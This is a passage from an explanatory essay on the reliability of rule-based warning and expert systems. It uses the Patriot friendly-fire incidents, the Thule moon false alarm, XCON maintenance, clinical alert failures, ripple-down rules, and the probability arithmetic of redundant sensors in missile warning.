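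The missing IFF reply is an example of the closed-world assumption. The computer used the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics that identified a hostile missile, so it counted the absence of evidence for a friend as evidence of an enemy. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for flying with failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure.

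The wrong match became fatal because two rules interacted badly. Broad matching criteria are defensible if someone will check the result, and a rule allowing immediate self-defence is defensible if the identification is nearly always right. Together they let an uncertain identification lead straight to a launch. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

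The crew also lacked information that might have raised doubts. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see where friendly aircraft were across the wider area. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, which the board thought made the accident more likely. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement but had little other information, whereas NORAD's staff in 1960 could draw on facts from outside the computer, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts.

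The US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Tornado and two other incidents. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots also shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot, and mistakenly tracked another, which responded by bombing a radar. In that last case, each side seems to have had understandable reasons for treating the other as hostile. The panel still called the Patriot a substantial success because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. On those figures, two of the eleven targets that Patriots destroyed were friendly aircraft.

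According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The British inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, but there the word means that a battery was working without full links to headquarters. The two findings are complementary, because more operator control would have helped little without better information. The panel also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine data from the Patriot's radar with data from other sensors.

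Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the problem "not exactly a surprise" and saying it was puzzled by the lack of a robust fix. The Army had some warning that Patriots could misidentify aircraft and left the weakness in place, whereas nobody at Thule seems to have foreseen that the moon could cause a false alarm.

### Proving that a rule set is complete

Defenders of rule-based systems could reply that engineers can find many of these faults before anyone uses the system. Ahuja repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Formal verification addresses that problem by using mathematical proof or exhaustive search to establish that a rule set has a stated property in every case within its domain.

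This example uses three invented rules for combining satellite and radar reports. Rule A raises an alert if satellites detect a launch and radar confirms it. Rule B stands the system down if a working radar detects nothing. Rule C raises an alert if satellites detect five or more launches, because a large attack may leave no time to wait for radar. The table covers every combination of inputs.

| Launches detected by satellite | Radar confirms a missile | Radar sees nothing | Radar is out of service |
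|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gap | Stand down | Gap |
| 1 to 4 | Alert | Stand down | Gap |
| 5 or more | Alert | Contradiction | Alert |

The check finds three gaps and one contradiction. A default rule that calls a human operator whenever no other rule applies would close the gaps. The contradiction requires a decision about whether Rule B or Rule C takes priority, which is much better made in advance than during an attack. Engineers can also test a safety property, such as "satellite data alone never causes an alert", which the bottom right-hand cell violates.

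Checking every combination of facts one by one soon becomes impractical. A rule set with 60 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion billion combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 36 years. Verification tools can often avoid this by ruling out large groups of cases at once. Some also explore sequences of events, so they could find the toy system's fault, which occurs when a missile rises during a radar restart. No comparable guarantee exists for a human analyst's judgement, which is a strong argument for rules when the concern is gaps and bad interactions.

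A program can flag a case that matches no rule because it only has to check that no condition is true. Wrong matches are much harder to detect because their conditions are true. If the moon and a missile produce the same recorded facts, the program must give the same answer for both, and adding rules about those facts cannot separate them. The moon would enter the table as "radar confirms a missile", and a proof that the table is complete would not reveal the mistake. The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 began with the same kind of error, when the warning system registered sunlight as missile launches.

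Engineers can add another fact that distinguishes the cases. A rule at Thule might have flagged any top-level alarm that produced no predicted impact points, and a rule in MYCIN might have rejected amniocentesis in a man. Such checks are useful, but someone has to think of each one, which is the qualification problem again. Wright suggests that some surprises may be so rare that they have not happened yet.

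Narrower rules are a more general remedy. If a rule accepts only events that closely resemble known threats, some events that it would have matched wrongly will no longer match, and the program can hand them to a person. Human review takes time, and the person may have only minutes to judge an unfamiliar event. A Patriot crew that believed a missile was about to hit them had only one minute.

Verification might still have prevented the Tornado's loss if engineers had applied it to the conditions in which the rules would be used, as well as to the rules themselves. The aircraft was following a published approach. Before the war began, a computer could have compared that approach, with no IFF reply, against the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and found that they matched. Someone would first have had to consider the airspace procedures and the criteria together and ask what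 would happen if a friendly aircraft did not reply.

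## What it takes to keep a rule set current

Formal checks can find gaps and contradictions before a system enters service, but people mostly discover wrong matches in use, as they did with the moon at Thule. After noticing an error, maintainers have to find the rules responsible, get the correction from an expert, edit the rules, retest them on old cases and put the new version into service. SIPRI's statement that rules need continuous and extensive updates implies that an organisation must repeat this cycle continually, with substantial work each time.

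Some of the best figures on keeping a rule set current come from XCON, a program that the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' orders. Digital offered hundreds of optional components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, and about one order in five arrived with something missing. XCON, which its developers first called R1, completed the orders and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. McDermott wrote the program at Carnegie Mellon University. His 1981 paper *The Formative Years* describes what happened when Digital put it to work.

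### From error report to new rule

A supervisor checked XCON's diagrams before technicians began assembly. From May to December 1980, Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports into five groups of roughly equal size: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and cases where XCON was right and the person reporting was confused. If each report concerned one problem, about 24% of orders had problems caused by the knowledge base, and another 16% led to reports that no change to the rules could resolve.

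In a formal test the previous autumn, six experts had checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, or 24 per 100 orders, and the developers fixed them all. Digital's staff expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long, but faults appeared in service at about the same rate as in the test. The comparison is loose, because orders had become more complex and McDermott's group had rewritten the program. His explanation is still persuasive: XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so fixing its mistakes on 50 of them was little evidence that it would get the next 50 right.

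Digital could notice errors because a person looked at the output and knew what a correct diagram should contain. Errors of omission are harder to notice. Hospitals use rules of this kind to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that defects can cause too many alerts or too few. Doctors may complain about pointless alerts, but they have no reason to complain when an alert fails to appear, and the paper reports that a shortage can go undetected for long periods.

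The next step is to find the rules responsible. Tracing works well if a rule fired wrongly, but less well if the right rule never fired. XCON's language had a policy for choosing between two matching rules: if one used all the facts the other used and more, the more specific rule went first. A programmer could therefore add a sensible, detailed rule and unknowingly stop an older one from firing, even though the older rule's text had not changed. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* attributes three common complaints to such control strategies: rules that become active when they should not, an unpredictable order of execution, and changes that are awkward to make.

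A list of the dependencies between rules would help, but not every organisation can produce one. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* found that most of the rule-writing tools at Partners, an American hospital group, could not generate reports.

The correction has to come from an expert, and experts find it hard to state what they know in advance. When XCON had 250 rules, McDermott guessed from its mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, and the special situations had taken twice as many as the basic task. Experts usually remembered a special situation only when they saw XCON get it wrong, and one mistake often prompted them to mention several related points. They swore that they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the job. He wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules, and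 later found that the experts had been mistaken.

Sometimes the expert and the user want different things. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing components to incomplete orders, but one plant complained when it did this. The plant assembled whatever it could and asked the customer about the rest, so its technicians had no use for diagrams that included the missing parts. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital made XCON configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without. The change took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work.

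Editing requires someone who knows the rule language. Digital's new maintainers needed about three months of practice before they could make suitable changes. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that Digital's own staff needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over the program. Digital later set up a training scheme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Editing was harder still in some hospital systems. According to *Construction and effectiveness evaluation of a knowledge-based infectious disease monitoring*, developers used to write clinical rules directly into the underlying program, where they were difficult to change.

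Retesting has to establish that the correction works and that it has not broken anything else. During the 1979 test, Digital reran each failed order alongside the next ten. This could show that the correction worked, but only rerunning the orders that XCON had previously got right would show whether the change had spoiled them. A stored library of old cases makes such reruns easy, but the library needs upkeep too. An old order may contain a part that Digital no longer sells, so its stored answer will be out of date. Menzies (1999) calls this the recursive maintenance problem in *Knowledge maintenance* and notes that most research ignores it.

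Installing the new version can itself cause errors. If sites install it on different days, they may give different answers to the same question in the meantime. Other software may change at the same time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new software releases among the causes of faulty hospital alerts, along with changes in medical advice, working practices and hospital policy.

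### Half the rules every year

XCON grew from about 850 rules at the end of 1980 to, by Polit's account, 2,500 a few years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200 after seven years, with about 50% of the rules changing every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week. The 50% figure does not show how large the changes were, because replacing a part number counts as much as rewriting every condition in a rule. It may also count a rule that changed five times in a year only once.

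The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 850 rules form about 361,000 pairs and 6,200 rules form about 19.2 million. The rule set grew about sevenfold and the number of pairs about 53-fold. If 60 rules change in a week, the maintainers have in principle about 370,000 pairs to consider, since each changed rule could affect any of the others.

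Most pairs of rules cannot really interact. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, so a rule about fitting modules into a cabinet would not compete with one about the layout of the room. If the 6,200 rules fell into 100 groups of 62, only about 189,000 pairs would be within groups, or 1% of the total. But this reduction depends on keeping the groups separate, and a rule in one group may still leave behind a fact that a rule in another group uses later.

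XCON's maintainers made only some of these changes to correct mistakes. Of the roughly 350 rules that XCON gained in the second half of 1980, about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave it new abilities, such as following a customer's special requirements and planning the layout of a room. Digital also kept introducing products. A program with a fixed job in a fixed environment would have needed fewer changes, but probably still some.

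At first, new rules were easy to add, and McDermott was pleased that XCON could take on unplanned tasks with virtually no change to its existing rules. But the additions left redundant rules and roundabout ways of doing simple things. In 1980 four people spent a total of about four months rewriting the program, cutting it from 750 rules to about 500 while adding some new abilities. Simplification alone accounted for about 150 of the removed rules. McDermott expected XCON to need at least one more such rewrite.

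By the late 1980s the program still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues report that it was becoming steadily harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call its maintenance a "nightmare". They write that one major difficulty was that nobody had clearly specified what each rule was for. Someone reading a rule alone could not easily tell whether it proposed an action, rejected one that another rule had proposed, or existed only to make another rule fire at the right moment.

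Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, to make these purposes explicit. Programmers had to assign each rule to a subtask and to a stage within it, such as proposing possible actions, eliminating some of them or carrying out the chosen one. Someone asking why XCON had never proposed a certain cabinet could start with the rules for proposing cabinets. This also let maintainers specialise in one part of the product range, which mattered because no one could know all of it.

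Soloway and colleagues assessed whether XCON's successor, written in RIME, would be easier to maintain. Digital's programmers were still writing it, so the assessment covers only its potential. The case for RIME is plausible, since programmers in other fields also find well-labelled modules easier to change. But XCON's problems became serious only after several years, so a conclusive comparison would have to run for about as long.

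Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON supports this, since its first maintenance group had 12 people looking after a program that one person had built in less than a year. But XCON may be unusual because it lasted long enough to need so much upkeep. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that turned astronomers' requests into settings for planning observations, and calls it one of very few rule-based expert systems that had entered operation.

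### Hospital alerts and threat libraries

An error in XCON could delay a delivery, but a faulty rule in a hospital's clinical decision support system (CDSS) can contribute to a patient's death. Even so, a 2016 analysis by the medical informatics researcher Adam Wright and colleagues found signs that malfunctions were widespread and that existing tests, monitoring and feedback were "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users". *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on legal liability for faulty clinical software, quotes the analysis.

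*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further cases from a range of healthcare organisations, including both false alarms and missed alerts. A common cause was a list of medication routes that included ones by which a drug does not reach the whole body, so a rule meant for tablets and injections might also react to a skin cream. A small mistake in such a list can make a rule malfunction even when its logic is entirely correct. Because the nine cases were selected, they cannot show how often such mistakes occur.

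A rule can also fail even if nobody has changed it. Changes to data codes, terminology or other parts of the software are common causes of defects in hospital alerts. Suppose a rule warns doctors to test a patient's thyroid when they prescribe drug number 40, and the pharmacy renumbers the drug as 7000. The rule still checks for number 40, so the alerts stop. A warning system could fail in the same way. If a new satellite reported brightness on a different scale, Rule 1 in the toy system might be triggered by every bonfire or by nothing at all.

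How the work is organised matters as well as the software. *Establishment, maintenance and application effect analysis of the prescription pre-review system*, a study of a large Chinese hospital, describes a rule base that pharmacists and engineers built together. Pharmacists lead its maintenance, with support from engineers. They track each drug's manufacturer and instructions, and revise warning levels as they review prescriptions. This makes errors quicker to correct, because the people who notice them also understand the subject.

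Military aircraft carry knowledge bases that are harder to keep current, because an opponent has reason to make them wrong. A threat library lists the frequencies, pulse patterns and other characteristics of known radars. The aircraft's computer compares incoming signals with the list and tells the pilot what kind of radar is sending them. The American F-35 fighter keeps this information in mission data files, which specialists prepare for particular regions. If an opponent changes a radar's pulse pattern, the old entry may no longer match. The specialists cannot write a new one until someone has recorded the new signal, and an opponent can leave a wartime setting unused until war begins.

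Narrow rules cause fewer false identifications but need more upkeep. The tighter criteria that the British inquiry called for in the Patriot would probably have saved the Tornado, but the Army would have had to prepare, test and revise a separate set for every theatre of war.

### Attaching corrections to cases

Paul Compton and colleagues in Australia developed ripple-down rules to make corrections easier, after struggling to maintain Garvan ES1, an expert system that added comments to hospital laboratory reports. Pathologists themselves maintained PEIRS, the group's first system to use the method in routine work. Edwards, Malor and colleagues (1993) write in *Peirs* that the difficulty of maintaining rules had limited earlier attempts to automate such comments.

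In its pure form, the method never deletes or edits a rule. An expert who disagrees with a conclusion adds an exception to the rule that produced it, and the system stores the case that prompted the exception. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) gives the example of a system with a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog. Given a toad, which also croaks, the system classifies it as a frog. The expert enters the correct answer and picks a feature that distinguishes the toad from the stored frog, such as its short back legs. The system then classifies a croaking animal as a frog unless it has short back legs.

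The same procedure would work on the toy warning system. Suppose Rule 1 has recorded a burning pipeline as a possible launch:

1. An analyst compares the fire with the launch that originally prompted Rule 1 and notices that the fire stayed in one place.
2. The analyst adds an exception: if the heat source does not move, record "fire" instead.
3. The system stores the pipeline fire with the exception and checks that the original launch still gives "possible launch".
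4. Later, a test missile rises almost straight towards the satellite. It seems to stay in one place, so the system records a fire.
5. The analyst adds an exception to the exception: if a stationary source grows rapidly brighter, record "possible launch" after all.

The system considers each exception only after the rule above it has matched, so a new exception cannot affect rules elsewhere. This leaves far fewer pairs of rules to check for conflicts. The analyst also doesn't have to define a missile launch, only to say how two particular cases differ, which experts seem to find much easier.

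According to Richards, the commercial version, LabWizard, had processed about 30 million patient reports by 2009, and 14 pathology laboratories had built about 100 knowledge bases with it. An expert took about one minute to add a rule, even in knowledge bases with thousands of rules. At that speed, 3,100 changes a year would take about 52 hours. XCON's maintainers could not have expected to save quite as much time, because XCON had to make about a thousand linked decisions per order, whereas a laboratory comment usually classifies one set of results. The one-minute figure also excludes the time the pathologist spends noticing the error. These figures cover use and maintenance time, but not how often the comments were right.

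With this method, an expert may have to add the same exception to several rules if they all lead to the same wrong answer. Researchers who arranged the rules in layers, so that one set could use another's conclusions, found that a local change could again have effects elsewhere. Step 4 above shows a more serious limit for warning. The exception was checked against stored cases but still hid a missile, because no stored case looked like that missile. It would have taken the test launch to reveal the mistake.

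One extension tries to warn the expert before that happens. It records the range of values in past cases for each conclusion and flags any new case that falls outside it. With this check, a missile that appeared stationary but was far brighter than any recorded fire would go to an analyst. The check also needed maintenance. Richards writes that the researchers had to add knowledge to stop needless warnings, such as not to check for ovulation in a male patient.

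Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write code, could also reduce the work of editing rules. An engineer could describe a false alarm and ask a model to draft an exception, or give it a hundred rules and ask which ones might conflict. The warning system would remain rule-based, because each approved rule would be ordinary text that other people could inspect.

The saving would depend on how many bad drafts got through. If a model drafted 3,100 changes a year and 95% were correct, 155 would be faulty. If testing caught 90% of those, 15 or 16 faulty rules would still enter service each year. Human programmers might do no better. But a bad rule in an order-checking program would probably be noticed within weeks, while one in a nuclear warning system might go unnoticed for decades. A language model can shorten the editing step and perhaps help find the responsible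 rules, but it can't make up for the lack of experience of an attack. It will also supply a threshold on request, whether or not anyone has the measurements to justify it.

### Learning without attacks

XCON's maintainers received a steady flow of corrected mistakes, but the people who maintain attack warning systems have never seen a nuclear missile attack. They have to revise their rules using evidence from rocket launches, exercises, simulations and false alarms, each of which tests something different.

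Launches give engineers good feedback on detection. Rockets now carry satellites into orbit more than 200 times a year, and several countries test missiles. Most satellite launches are public knowledge, so engineers can compare the list of known launches with what the sensors reported and find the misses. If the warning satellites had detected 300 out of 300, the true miss rate for similar launches would probably be below about 1%, since a system that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of detecting all 300. But most of these rockets lift off one at a time from known sites, with no one trying to hide them, so the result is much weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a hundred missiles rising together while an attacker jams the radars.

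Exercises and simulations can include an attack by a hundred missiles. But people have to write the scenarios, and they may well make the same assumptions as the people who wrote the rules. In 1960, for example, a scenario writer who did not think of the moon would not have tested how the radar at Thule responded to it. Simulating attacks on live equipment can also cause false alarms, as happened in November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's operational displays.

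Engineers can also test a rule set on old recordings. Menzies describes a program that compared published theories about nerves and glands with the experimental data published in support of them. It found errors that nobody had noticed, although the theories had appeared in refereed journals. Warning engineers could similarly replay years of stored satellite and radar data through their rules after each change. They could also run the old and new versions side by side on live data for several months and examine every disagreement. Both tests are good at revealing new false alarms, but they reveal new misses only for the kinds of launch that the data contain.

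False alarms are the nearest equivalent to XCON's problem reports. At Thule, engineers corrected for at least some of the causes that the alarms revealed. But engineers respond to a false alarm by adding an exception or tightening a condition, and either change can only reduce the number of alerts. Nothing comparable happens to show them that the system would now miss a real attack.

The effect could build up slowly. Suppose each exception would independently hide a real attack in 0.5% of the ways an attack might unfold. After 20 exceptions, the chance of missing an attack would be about 9.5%, even if every exception had prevented false alarms and passed its tests. A careful organisation would therefore test each exception against a set of simulated attacks as well as the false alarm that prompted it. The value of those tests would still depend on how well people had imagined the attacks.

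### Stable physics and new weapons

Some warning rules rest on facts that hardly change. A large rocket has to burn a great deal of fuel, which produces heat, and once its engines stop, gravity determines the path of a simple warhead. A rule based on these facts should last longer than one based on Digital's catalogue. That part of the system probably doesn't need "continuous and extensive updates".

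However, stable physics does not guarantee a stable rule set. Menzies points out that a knowledge base may never settle, even if its subject does. He cites an expert system Compton had worked on, where there was always one more important change to make. At the Thule warning station, engineers learned in October 1960 what the rising moon could do to their radar, although the moon itself had not changed. Such discoveries should become rarer as engineers gain experience with a system, until new equipment introduces different weaknesses.

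The weapons themselves also change. Kiremidjian and colleagues gave new weapons, new means of collecting intelligence and political developments as reasons why a battlefield warning system would need frequent updates. Some of these would affect even the toy system's physical rules:

| Change | Condition that no longer holds | What the toy system records |
|---|---|---|
| A missile's engine burns for only 18 seconds | Rule 1 requires 20 seconds of heat | Nothing |
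| A small cruise missile flies low, with a faint exhaust | Rule 1 requires a bright source | Nothing |
| A missile arrives from a side that no radar faces | Rule 2 requires a radar report | "Possible launch" only |
| A glide vehicle separates from its rocket and manoeuvres | Rule 2 requires a ballistic path | "Possible launch" only |

The third row has a precedent. In 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could put a warhead into low orbit, so that it could approach the United States from the south while the radars at Thule and its sister stations watched the north. Glide vehicles are the more recent problem. Russia announced in December 2019 that it had put one, Avangard, into service. A rocket lifts it, so infrared satellites should still detect the launch. It then glides through the upper atmosphere and can change course, so a computer cannot predict its target from gravity and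 its present speed alone. Rule 3, which requires a predicted impact point on national territory, would also become unreliable.

Governments usually learn about such weapons from flight tests and intelligence reports, years before anyone could use them in war. This is an advantage over XCON's maintainers, who often learned of a gap from a failed order. The physical rules are therefore likely to need major revision only in occasional bursts. The data and connections they depend on, such as maps, data formats and the catalogue of objects in orbit, need updating much more often.

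A major revision may also require new sensors as well as new rules. A ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon. If one ignores the slight bending of radar waves by the atmosphere, a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km comes into view about 3,700 km away, and a vehicle gliding at 50 km comes into view about 800 km away. At 6 km per second, a radar near the target would give about ten minutes' warning of the warhead and a little over two minutes' warning of the glider. The toy rule that deletes "possible launch" after five minutes without a radar report would have discarded the satellite's warning long before the glider came into view. Engineers could lengthen that limit and write a new rule for objects that change course, but to recover the lost warning time they would need another sensor, such as satellites that can track the glider's heat from above.

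## How redundancy changes the odds of false alarms and misses

Adding a second sensor can recover lost warning time, and it also gives the warning system two reports to compare. Engineers then have to write a rule for cases where the reports disagree. With the same two sensors, one rule can produce about 200 times as many false alarms as another.

### Either, both, or two out of three

A channel here means a sensor and the software that interprets its signals. The examples in this section assume that each channel has a 1% chance each day of reporting an attack that is not happening and, if an attack does happen, a 5% chance of missing it. These figures are illustrative, as are those below for shared causes, timing and the chance of an attack.

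Suppose also that the channels are independent, so the chance that both err is the product of their separate chances.

If the system raises an alarm when either channel reports an attack, it avoids a false alarm on an ordinary day only if neither channel reports one. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the chance of a false alarm is 1.99%, almost double the 1% for a single channel. But the system now misses an attack only if both channels miss it, which lowers the chance of a miss from 5% to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

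If the system raises an alarm only when both channels report an attack, a false alarm requires both to err on the same day. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The chance that both channels detect a real attack is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the system misses 9.75% of attacks, nearly twice the 5% that a single channel misses.

So redundancy reduces false alarms only in designs that require agreement, and with two channels, requiring agreement increases misses. A third channel eases this trade-off. Suppose the system raises an alarm when at least two of three channels report. Any of three pairs could err while the remaining channel does not, or all three could err, so the chance of a false alarm is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Replacing 0.01 with 0.05 in this calculation, and 0.99 with 0.95, gives the chance of a miss, about 0.73%. Both are lower than the 1% and 5% for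 a single channel.

Engineers call this kind of design *k*-out-of-*n* voting, because it needs at least *k* reports from *n* channels. If each channel independently reports with probability *q*, then

P(alarm) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* channels from *n*. On an ordinary day *q* is 1%, and the sum gives the chance of a false alarm. During an attack *q* is 95%, and the chance of a miss is one minus the sum. With 2-out-of-4 voting, false alarms come to 0.06% and misses to 0.05%. If engineers could keep adding independent channels, they could make both errors as rare as they liked.

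The American rule, as Saltini and colleagues describe it, is somewhere between these designs. A satellite detection needs confirmation from ground radars or airborne detectors. But a radar aircraft covers only the region around it, so in most places the rule probably amounts to requiring both satellite and ground radar detections.

The results also depend on what counts as agreement. Two independent channels with a 1% daily error rate would both err on the same day about once in 27 years, but a radar report eight hours after a satellite report does not confirm it. If a radar report counts only when it arrives within 15 minutes after the satellite's, chance agreement falls to about once in 2,600 years. Requiring both reports to concern the same place would make it rarer still. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) treat time similarly in their model of how the United States or Russia might mistake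 a false alarm for an attack, using Poisson processes, in which events arrive at random at some average rate.

### When one cause misleads every channel

An estimate of 2,600 years is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds. *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's lecture slides on reliability engineering, gives the example of two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe fitting. If solids plug the fitting, both sensors fail to detect high pressure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, such failures can undo the effect of redundancy, and the first guideline on modelling them appeared in a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

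The most widely used model has one extra number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. If each channel has a false-alarm probability of *p*, the chance that all *n* channels raise a false alarm together is about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

The term β*p* is the chance that a shared cause misleads every channel, and the rest is the chance that they all err separately.

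If β = 0.1, one error in ten has a shared cause. For two channels, the shared part is 0.1% and the separate part is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is 0.108%, about eleven times the figure for independent channels. Adding a third channel that must also agree lowers the total only to 0.100%, and even a tenth channel would make almost no further difference. To get below 0.1%, engineers would have to remove shared causes or make each channel more accurate.

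Counted by day, the two channels would now agree on a false alarm about once every two and a half years instead of once every 27 years. The 15-minute window would hardly help, since a shared cause may well mislead both channels at the same time.

This table applies the model to misses as well, again with β = 0.1.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared causes | Misses, independent | Misses, shared causes |
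|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.108% | 9.75% | 9.3% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.124% | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 14.3% | about 13% |

Shared causes slightly reduce misses when both channels must report, because the two channels now tend to miss the same attacks. At β = 1, two channels behave exactly like one. The case for 2-out-of-3 voting is also stronger than before, because its false alarms in the table are now almost as rare as those of the both-channel rule, and it misses less than an eighth as many attacks.

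A β of 0.1 is plausible but fairly pessimistic. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety equipment, with about 40 questions, such as whether the channels are physically separate, use different technology and have different maintenance staff. The answers lead to a β of 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and 0.005 to 0.05 for logic solvers, the units that combine the sensors' readings. Even a β of 0.01 would roughly double the both-channel rule's false alarm rate, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

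These ranges may not apply to missile warning. The standard was written for factories and refineries, where the usual concern is equipment that fails to respond, and β could be quite different for false alarms. The data are also poor in nuclear power, the field that has studied the problem longest. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls them "extremely sparse" and uses simulated failures to compare estimation methods.

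The model assumes that a cause affects either one channel or all of them, so it cannot represent a fault that affects two radars but not a satellite. Rausand also points out that the model keeps each channel's total failure rate fixed. If engineers eliminate a shared cause, the model counts those failures as separate ones, though in reality they might disappear.

### How likely an attack is after an alarm

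The chance that an alarm is false depends on how often attacks happen, as well as on the system's 0.01% chance of a false alarm each day. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, or about one attack in 2,700 years. In a billion days there would be about 1,000 attacks, and a system that needs both channels would detect about 900 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms on the other days, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be real.

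This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols is

P(attack, given an alarm) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the chance of an attack before the alarm (the prior), *d* is the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm. With the shared causes, *f* rises to 0.108%, and the billion days contain about 1.08 million false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real falls to 0.08%.

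The rule also shows how much a second report raises the odds of an attack. A channel reports 95% of attacks and gives a false report on 1% of ordinary days, so one report multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. A second report multiplies them by 95 again if it is independent, but by only about nine if β = 0.1.

In peacetime, then, officers should expect nearly every alarm to be false, even when two channels agree. In a crisis the same alarm can justify a very different conclusion, because an attack was more likely to begin with:

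| Chance of an attack that day, before any report | After one channel reports | After both report, independent | After both report, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | 89% |

The sensors are identical in all three rows. Officers can reasonably use a higher prior in a crisis, just as NORAD's deputy commander reasonably thought an attack less likely in 1960 because Khrushchev was in New York. But nobody can measure the prior. No one has the experience to tell a day with a one in 1,000 chance of nuclear attack from a day with a one in 100 chance, yet after one report the probability of attack is 9% on the first day and 49% on the second.

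Officers could also count the same evidence twice. If they are already worried because of an earlier alert from the same satellite, a new alert from it adds much less than the table suggests.

A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because more missiles are launched. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, writes that crews at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the American infrared satellites, typically detect between six and 20 missiles in a quiet shift, but that hundreds may be fired in a day in recent wars. Suppose each channel's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5% while the prior probability of attack rose to one in 1,000. Agreement between two independent channels would then imply a 27% chance of attack. An officer who accounted for the higher prior but not the higher false-alarm rate would put the chance at 90%.

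The base rate also affects which alarm rule makes sense. With a base rate of one in a million, switching from the both-channel rule to the either-channel rule would add one false alarm about every 50 days and prevent one missed attack about every 29,000 years. The switch would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than 200,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. With a base rate of one in 100, a miss would have to do only about 21 times as much harm.

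American forces use different warning standards for different missions. Hayes analyses a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. For short-range missile attacks on troops overseas, the instruction describes "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in return for speed. Warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous". The difference fits the arithmetic, since short-range missile attacks are fairly common in wartime and a false alarm may only send soldiers into shelters.

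The instruction may since have been replaced, as Hayes notes, but its account of the trade-off is unlikely to be out of date. According to the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Hayes thinks the repeated demand for unambiguous information is probably misleading, because real information is usually degraded. The 0.9% figure supports this view, because almost all of a system's alarms could be false even if it met a very strict standard for false alarms.

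### What infrared and radar each add

Dual phenomenology applies the both-channel rule to sensors chosen to share as few causes of error as possible. Infrared satellites can detect a missile only while its engine burns, but according to the encyclopaedia article *Early warning satellite*, they are hard to jam because they only receive radiation. Radar adds a prediction of where the missile will land.

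Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like rocket exhaust to a satellite, but it leaves no radar track. Similarly, the moon set off a false alarm on the radar at Thule, but it has no exhaust plume for a satellite to detect. For errors like these, β should be close to zero, and requiring satellite and radar to agree should work nearly as well as it does for independent channels.

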